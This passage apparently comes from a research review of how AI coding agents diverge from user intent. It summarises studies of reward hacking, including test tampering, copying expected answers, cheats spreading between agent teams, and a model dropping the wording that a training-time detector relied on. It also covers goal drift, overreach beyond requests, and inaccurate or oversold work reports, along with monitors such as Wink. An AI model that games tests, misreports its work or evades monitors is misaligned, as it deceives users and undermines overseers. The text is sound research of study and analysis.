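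The detectors' performance also depends on the setting. On another set of problems with planted opportunities to cheat, the main activation-only version had an AUC of only 0.634, although a similar version reached 0.917.

A sign of cheating can also become unreliable once training penalizes it. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model for passing visible tests and subtracted a penalty whenever a detector based on word frequencies flagged its code. The model kept cheating but dropped the comments and wording that the detector relied on. The detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while an activation-based detector that was not used in training still flagged 96 per cent of the shortcuts. When activation-based detectors supplied a strong penalty instead, cheating fell from 82–91 per cent of passing solutions to 1–5 per cent.

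### Shortcuts that do not pay

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed traces of Qwen-Turbo working on real software problems and recorded how often runs with each kind of suspicious behaviour passed the final tests. The average pass rate across all runs was 59.99 per cent.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
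| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the repair to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the actual solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Runs that tampered with the tests or overfitted to them passed less often than average. The Qwen Team had already closed several loopholes, for example by removing later versions of the code from the project's history, and suggests that this made such behaviour less rewarding. Alternatively, agents may tamper when a problem is too hard for them. Comparing runs on the same problem, as Jiang and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

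Passing is weak evidence that an agent did not overfit to the visible tests. By these figures, about 26 per cent of passing runs had overfitted, compared with 30 per cent of all runs. The review detects behaviour in finished traces but does not measure how strongly the agent pursued any goal.

The team then trained a model with a monitor that penalised suspicious steps. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that triggered the monitor fell from 37.76 to 1.31 per cent, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the results, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts the monitor does not detect. They tried to limit this by having a reviewing agent search for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

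### When the test itself is wrong

An escalation channel is a tool that lets an agent report a problem to a human reviewer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used nine contest problems with defective tests, most of which could reject a valid solution. Because a correct program may fail such tests, these problems help separate the goal of writing a correct program from the goal of passing. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions.

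| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy against reward hacking | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the remaining cases all came from the other two, which were Gemini models. The share of problems solved did not detectably change. Agents filed reports in 154 runs, and all but one report named the real defect.

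These models changed their behaviour when given a way to report a bad test, which suggests that passing the tests was not their overriding goal, since reporting would not have helped them pass. However, the prompts also told them that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so they may have been following that advice. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reporting tool from that of the advice.

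The study counted a run as reward hacking if either of two checks flagged it. A language model looked for answers copied into the submitted code, and a separate program checked whether either test file had changed during the run. The checks can disagree because an agent can copy an expected answer into its solution without changing the test files, or it might edit a test and still submit a good solution.

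Edits of this last kind were common. Of the 95 runs in which agents edited a test file, 70 ended with a correct solution, often after a test had wrongly rejected it. Only 10 were confirmed cases of an agent making a wrong solution pass. Excluding the 70 would lower the hacking rate from 23.6 to about 15 per cent without either measure, and from 5.3 to about 4 per cent with both, so hacking falls under either count. But agents mentioned the edit in their submission in only 3 of the 95 runs, and a user might object to finding out later even if they were glad the test had been corrected.

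Reading a test file without changing it did not count as hacking. The rule is sensible, because a programmer who wants to know why a test fails will usually open the file. Yet in most of the hacks that the code-reading model confirmed, the agent first opened the file of test cases and then copied the expected answers into its code. The written policy that some agents received prohibits reading the checker "to reverse-engineer the minimum passing intervention", but applying that clause requires knowing why the agent opened the file, which the step alone does not show. If the `total` agent opens the test file after step 2 and finds the number 12, it could use that number to repair the function or to fake the repair.

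Noticing a bad test is no better at predicting what an agent will do. In 1,800 runs, including some under a fifth condition, a monitor found concerns about the tests in the agents' reasoning or code comments 797 times, but in the submitted answer only 213 times. An agent that notices a bad test may report it, work honestly despite it, or edit it. Which of these the agents did depended heavily on what they could do about the problem and what they had read about it.

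### Agents that take over a drifting trace

A divergence can also develop gradually. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. One of their scores compares investments with and without this pressure:

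drift = share of budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. An agent that puts more into the right stocks under pressure scores 0. The four models of the time scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when a plain prompt set profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it set low emissions. Prompts that strongly emphasised the goal reduced drift significantly. Arike and colleagues also found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the trace became longer.

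They cite Dennett's intentional stance and make no claims about the models' internal states. Their score detects departure from one assigned goal, so an agent that ignores its instructions and single-mindedly maximises profit would score as drifting badly, even though it is goal-directed.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with later models. Apart from minor fluctuations, models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over a simulation in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted for 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B usually continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

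Of the studies so far, this comes closest to showing that earlier steps can predict a divergence. The experimenters held the earlier trace constant and observed what each model did next, so they know the trace made the difference. The coding equivalent would be an agent that takes over a session in which another agent has already loosened two tests. But the drifting trace came from a single simulation. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by insurance status while messages urged them to consider medical need.

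In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's obedience to its system prompt in a direct conflict was a poor predictor of what it would do after a long and misleading trace. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages. The researchers had a user directly contradict the system prompt and counted how often each model kept to the prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always did, and they also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B kept to the prompt next most often but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings.

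*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes goal drift in coding agents as well. The agents had to add features to a program while following a constraint in the system prompt. Whether they broke the constraint depended on how well it fit the values the model had learned, the pressure against it, and how much had accumulated in the trace.

Such drift can be hard to spot while it is happening. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal through steps that each look reasonable. For example, an agent that has already found the actress it needs keeps searching for facts about her film. They had a second model watch such agents and step in when they strayed. This supervisor raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.84 points without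 special training and by 6.66 points with it. In a team of agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse.

### After a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more directly how other agents' work influences an agent, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. It was told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

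Working alone, 7 per cent of the Luna agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. When it contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
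|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44 per cent is far above its rate when working alone, probably because the team instructions explained that the automatic check would accept anything that passed the tests the agent could see. When Vaid gave single agents the same explanation, 30 of 68 cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the bad test in all 84 runs. The difference may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

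An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating is permitted or by showing how to do it. Vaid found signs of both. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the same code came with a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. The code had given them a working method without approval.

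The influence of an accepted cheat depended on what remained in the prompt. After seeing one, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively.

An observer who knew what was in the shared file could have predicted Luna's cheating very well, while one who had seen only Luna's solo runs would have predicted almost none. But that prediction is based on Luna's circumstances. Vaid did not examine whether Luna's debugging steps gave any warning or how goal-directed Luna was.

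Ordinary debugging can uncover a cheat that then spreads. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that noticed a way to make unproved statements pass while working around a fault in a proof checker. Other agents found the false proofs in a shared library. How much such exposure matters is hard to tell outside controlled experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, in another case, agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid avoids this problem by deciding what each agent sees.

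### Too much pursuit or too little?

Stronger goal pursuit may raise the risk of divergence, because an agent set on an outcome will look for another way to reach it, such as editing a test, when the direct way is blocked. Weak pursuit could just as plausibly raise the risk, because the agent will then change course in response to the latest email, test result or teammate's suggestion.

Training results give some support to the idea that shortcuts come from strong pursuit of a goal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for passing visible tests, most of its passing solutions became cheats. But the training may have taught the model to repeat a particular trick by habit rather than to pursue passing more strongly. Their prompts, which urge the model to pursue the goal "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", are a more direct test. Removing those words did not reduce shortcuts where the model could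 edit the tests, which counts against the idea, at least for this small model.

In Gomez's runs without the policy or the escalation channel, the three models that exchanged the most messages per run (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5) also hacked the most. Their long runs could equally be a sign of persistence or of difficulty, and eight models are too few to tell. The OpenAI models, which had short runs, also lacked the text-editing tool that the others had.

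The drift experiments suggest that the agents pursued their goals weakly. Prompts that insisted on the goal reduced drift, but they also told the agent to ignore the competing goal, which made the instruction clearer as well as stronger. Menon and colleagues found stronger evidence. Several models recognised the correct goal after taking over and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. They seem to have known what to do but done only part of it, much as Everitt and colleagues' models stopped measuring blocks too early.

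In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, the goal in the system prompt changed from profit to low emissions partway through, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They may have been holding firmly to the old goal, or they may have been copying the pattern of their earlier steps. If they were holding to the old goal, their resistance to drift has a drawback. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold steadily to a goal may also be harder to correct.

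Vaid's results are similarly ambiguous. The Luna agents that copied a cheat may have cared little about the rule against it, or they may have cared a great deal about having their work accepted and lacked only a method. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty file. Agents that want acceptance would be expected to cheat after learning that honest work will not get it, but agents might also cheat because they have lost confidence in the honest approach.

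The two ideas are compatible if they concern different goals. An agent that strongly wants a passing test but only weakly wants a correct function will edit the test, and an observer could call its pursuit strong or weak depending on which goal they consider. None of these studies measured how strongly an agent pursued either goal separately from the cheating or drift that this strength was meant to explain.

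An experimenter could first give a range of agents problems with no visible tests and measure how fully each agent uses its ability to write correct code. Other problems would measure how hard each agent works to pass tests when correctness is not at stake, for example by asking for any program that produces a given list of outputs. All the agents would then receive problems with a faulty test that they can edit. If the agents that had worked hardest to pass tests cheated most, the better explanation would be that they strongly pursue passing tests. If cheating was most common among agents that had made little use of their ability to write correct code, the problem would be that they only weakly pursue what the user wanted.

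## Divergence from user intent in real coding sessions

The experimenters in the last section could recognise a shortcut because they had designed the task. In everyday work, only the user knows what they wanted, and they may not explain it until the agent has got it wrong. Researchers who study real sessions therefore rely heavily on users' objections to identify divergence.

### What developers objected to

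Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. The developers had published these records of their work with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. About three-fifths of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

Tang and colleagues count a divergence only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back. In the second ending of the `total` example, the changed test counts if the user replies "I wanted you to fix the function", but not if the user never opens the test file or repairs the test by hand without comment.

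A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint may only make sense in light of an earlier request. It extracted 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quoted evidence supported each one, and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93 per cent genuine.

| Form of divergence | Share of episodes | A frequent cause, with its share of that form |
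|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% | Not following a clear instruction (73.7%) |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Underspecified request (44.1%) |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | Unclear from the log (48.2%) |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Unclear from the log (49.5%) |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the fault | 11.6% | Acting before learning enough (41.0%) |
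| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Expanding the scope of the task (67.0%) |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode can have several labels. Another 2.9 per cent of episodes involved malformed commands or similar slips.

Most of the harm was minor. In 90.5 per cent of episodes the developer lost only time and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But among episodes with a resolution recorded in the log, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3 per cent.

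### A competing goal or a misunderstanding?

Some of these forms of divergence provide little evidence about whether the agent had a goal of its own. In one session a developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. An agent that wanted only to satisfy the developer could have made the same choice, because the request allowed either scrolling or separate pages.

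Misdiagnosis is the form of divergence closest to debugging, and it also looks more like haste than a competing goal. One agent received a list of errors in particular files, told the developer that those files did not exist in the project, and blamed an outdated configuration. The developer ran the build again and got errors in the same files. One diagnostic run might have prevented the misdiagnosis.

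Violated constraints are better candidates for a competing goal, since the developer had told the agent what they wanted. One developer asked for a small database change that would let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. However, Tang and colleagues assign most violations to a residual category, which records that the agent did not follow a clear instruction but not why. They attribute another 4.9 per cent to the agent's usual practice overriding an explicit preference. For example, agents added checks for unusual cases to scripts that developers had asked them to keep minimal. Such an agent may be pursuing thoroughness against the user's wishes, or it may write every script that way out of habit.

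In 39 per cent of these episodes of overreach, the agent also misread the request, so overreach does not necessarily show that an agent has its own agenda. In one case, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent apparently took the question for a complaint and changed the format, and the developer explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape.

Inaccurate reports are consistent with a goal of appearing finished. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next attempt to use the feature failed because a database column was missing. However, an agent that believed its work was complete would have given the same answer, and in nearly half of such episodes the log does not show the cause.

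Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and signs of completion because these are easier to measure than honesty or respect for a developer's rules. If they are right, the trend could mean that training is strengthening a goal that competes with the user's, but it could equally mean that training is removing some bad habits and leaving others.

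The causes are also less certain than the forms. Two people who labelled the same 100 episodes chose the same causes 65 per cent of the time and the same forms 79 per cent of the time. The model matched their agreed answer 72 per cent of the time for causes and 84 per cent for forms.

### Objections that nobody made

The 13,778 episodes that failed the second pass show a risk in inferring intentions from traces. Tang and colleagues told the extracting model to count only conduct that the developer objected to. In about 39 per cent of the rejected records, the model still flagged an agent for something the developer had let pass, such as taking an unrequested step or not asking first. These records made up about 18 per cent of everything the model extracted.

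The model had assumed that the developer shared its idea of how an agent should behave. A human reader can easily do the same. Someone who believes agents should never edit tests would see a divergence in the second ending of the `total` trace even if the user had said earlier that the test was out of date.

Most of the other rejected records depended on things the log did not show. The most common kind, at 36 per cent of rejections, was a claim that the agent had not done something, when it might have done it out of view.

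A general instruction to check the evidence did not prevent these mistakes. When Tang and colleagues removed the descriptions of typical errors from the second-pass prompt, leaving only the basic criterion, the model accepted many more episodes. They inspected 30 of the new ones, and 27 were wrong.

The opposite mistake is to treat every objection as a divergence. More than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from an early release of the collection that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. By September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, or 50.2 per cent if interruptions of the agent are included.

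Agents did not necessarily diverge from user intent half the time, because the pushback label also covers users who change their minds. One example in the labelling instructions is "on second thought, skip the tests", which a user could say to an agent that had been writing tests as asked. The model that applied the labels also made mistakes. It agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

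Using a stricter method, Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. The gap is partly due to the fact that several complaints can belong to one episode. Both methods also miss some of the worst sessions, because SWE-chat has no record of sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

### Reports that go beyond the evidence

Researchers can compare an agent's report with its trace instead of relying on objections. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 reports from SWE-chat and found that 37.2 per cent contained at least one claim that the trace contradicted or did not support.

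A stricter criterion gives a far lower figure. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions that looked for overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than it is. The analysis found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, and agents seriously weakened or evaded checks on their work in 1.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues' definition of an unfaithful claim also covers minor errors, such as an agent miscounting the files it has created.

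Some unfaithful claims began as sensible debugging. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 25 of them, the agent presented a possible cause as an established one. One agent, trying to find out why an audio program was silent, delegated an assessment and learned that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, it stated as fact that this component carried none. The agent had written a replacement that compiled, but compiling did not show why the original was silent.

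In Zeller's terms, the agent had reported a hypothesis as a conclusion. A reader who saw only the report would think the diagnosis had been more thorough than it was.

Much more often, in 69 per cent of the claims, the agent overstated what it had achieved. One agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, the coding scaffold, because startup had been hanging. The new version passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. It hung again immediately. The trace up to that point looked like careful work, because the agent had run a test and accurately reported that it passed. As with `total`, passing the test did not mean that the program worked, but the agent treated it as proof.

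### Loops and reminders

Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, looked for misbehaviour while agents were still working. Wink is a system that Meta runs alongside its engineers' coding agents. The researchers first read hundreds of traces that engineers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into types. A language model then looked for these types in 42,920 traces from five weeks of ordinary use and found at least one in 29.2 per cent. They also compared two Anthropic models:

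| Misbehaviour | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Making unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Repeatedly failing to use a tool | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Opus followed instructions better than Sonnet but got stuck in loops more often, so using repetitive debugging as a sign of divergence would have led to the wrong conclusion that Opus diverged more. Engineers may have given Opus harder problems, which could explain the extra loops. In that case, the loops would be a sign of difficulty, as the long searches in Shu and colleagues' collection probably were.

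Within one model, traces with loops might still contain more divergence than traces without them, but loops are too rare to reveal most of it. Even if every Sonnet trace with a loop also contained a failure to follow instructions, looking for loops would find only 12 per cent of those failures. The limit is 27 per cent for Opus and 33 per cent for the five-week sample.

Loops are also hard to define. Nanda and colleagues' indicators include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. The `total` agent edits the same file in steps 3, 4 and 6, and again in step 8 if it repairs the function, but it learns something between most of these edits, so it is making progress. Nanda and colleagues count a loop only if the agent makes little or no progress, so the classifier must judge what each step achieved. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) similarly instructs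 its judging model to evaluate "semantic intent and trajectory effects rather than surface differences".

When Wink detects misbehaviour, it adds a message, hidden from the engineer, to the agent's prompt. The message might tell the agent to stop rereading an unchanged file, or remind it of the original task. Another model then reads the next 15 steps and counts the agent as recovered if it has stopped that misbehaviour and is making progress. Agents recovered in 90.9 per cent of the 5,194 traces with one intervention and in 79.1 per cent of the 5,360 with several.

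The first figure overstates Wink's success because, if the first message fails, Wink is likely to send another, which moves the trace into the second group. The rate across both groups is 85 per cent. Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when a message arrived late. Comparisons with agents that received no messages show the effect better. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6 per cent of its checks when it only monitored agents and in 15.1 per cent when it also intervened. In a separate 15-day trial, engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often per session.

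If an agent returns to the user's request after a reminder, that is some evidence against a strong competing goal. An agent with such a goal would be more likely to ignore the reminder or find a way around it, whereas one that had lost track of the request would return to it. However, models also tend to follow the latest instruction, whatever they were doing before. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that the agent had ignored the reminder in 37 per cent of them. Researchers could look for competing goals in those traces, once they had ruled out broken tools and confusion.

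Wink's classifiers can flag an agent for departing from its instructions even when the engineer hasn't objected, so they could make the same mistake as Tang and colleagues' extractor. Nanda and colleagues allowed up to 20 per cent of each classifier's alarms to be false.

### How many alarms would be false

The share of false alarms depends on how common the problem is as well as on the quality of the detector. Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of sessions with severe overselling and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. At a prevalence of 1.8 per cent, 180 of every 10,000 sessions contain severe overselling, and the detector catches 162 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,820 sessions, which makes 491 false alarms. Only 162 of the 653 alarms are right, or about 25 per cent. In general:

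share of alarms that are right = (p × c) ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the prevalence, c is the share of real cases that the detector catches and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The same detector would do much better or worse with other problems from this section:

| What the detector looks for | Prevalence | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that is hard to reverse (Tang and colleagues) | about 0.05% of sessions | 1% |
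| Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions | 25% |
| Any misbehaviour (Nanda and colleagues) | 29.2% of traces | 88% |
| Any unfaithful claim (Yang and colleagues) | 37.2% of reports | 91% |

A real detector, built by Yang and colleagues, shows the same pattern. It compares each claim in a report with the trace that led up to it, and it caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims. Judging by their published scores, it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the faithful claims, and about 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. But roughly a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful. If only 1.8 per cent had been, about 40 per cent of the alarms would have been correct.

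Debugging steps would make a much weaker detector. The long searches that Shu and colleagues counted were only about 1.4 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. If they were also about 1.4 times as common in sessions with severe overselling as in other sessions, seeing one would raise the probability of severe overselling from 1.8 to only 2.4 per cent.

A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if someone can check each alarm quickly. Reviewing 653 sessions to find 162 bad ones is far less work than reviewing 10,000. But an alarm does not prove what an agent was trying to do. This problem grows with scale, and it matters for companies such as OpenAI, which monitors its own staff's coding agents.

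### Do earlier steps predict an objection?

All these methods detect a divergence only after it has begun. No published study seems to have tested whether an agent's debugging steps predict later pushback from its user.

The closest study is Wang, Chen and colleagues' *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026). They divided real conversations with coding agents into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent declared it had finished. A language model labelled the segments for 24 features. Some described the agent's work, such as looping, too little testing or inadequate debugging, and others described the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work.

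On benchmark tasks, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower when the agent debugged or tested inadequately. In real use, where success meant that developers merged the code or that it survived into the final version, most of these differences were smaller and less certain. A request to undo the work was one of the clearer signs of failure, associated with a success rate 13 points lower when measured by code survival.

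This analysis relates the debugging and the user's reply to what happened to the code, but not to each other. The labels could not settle whether the two are related anyway, because the labelling model had access to the user's next message, if there was one, when it labelled the agent's work. A complaint may have led it to rate the debugging as worse.

Wang and colleagues then trained a critic, a smaller model that scores a segment without seeing the user's reply. The best version predicted whether the code would survive with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. It read the whole segment, including the agent's final edits, so its score does not show how much the early steps contributed. Critics trained only on benchmark traces scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real work. A debugging pattern that reliably precedes failure on a benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of failure in an ordinary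 session.

Other researchers have used information about a user to predict that user's objections. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded sessions and gives each one a list of what the real person wanted and under what conditions. *TellOnce* (2026) simulates a user from a person's stated preferences and past interactions. Across 790 judgements, its simulated user identified 95 per cent of the cases where five researchers would have corrected an agent, and 86 per cent of its corrections were ones they would have made. Both simulations respond to what the agent has just done, and neither study tests whether the agent's earlier debugging steps predict an objection.

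Tang and colleagues found that a session was more likely to have an episode of divergence if the previous session in the same project had at least one (51.9 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent if it had none). The same developer, code and unfinished problem often carry over between sessions, and any of these could explain the link.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, the command an agent uses to present a finished plan makes up 0.1 per cent of all tool calls, but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before a user interrupts. Users often object as soon as they learn what the agent plans to do. A written plan may therefore be a better early warning than the debugging that preceded it, at least for a user who reads it.

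SWE-chat contains the data needed to test directly whether an agent's debugging steps predict user objections. Researchers could cut each session just before the edit that the user objected to, and cut other sessions by the same user at similar points where no objection followed. People who had not seen the rest of each session would label the debugging steps. The researchers would then predict the objections from the request and the difficulty of the task, first without the debugging labels and then with them. If the labels improved the predictions, the steps would contain information about upcoming objections that the request and task difficulty did not. The researchers would have to exclude objections in which the user had changed their mind, because the agent's debugging could not have predicted those.
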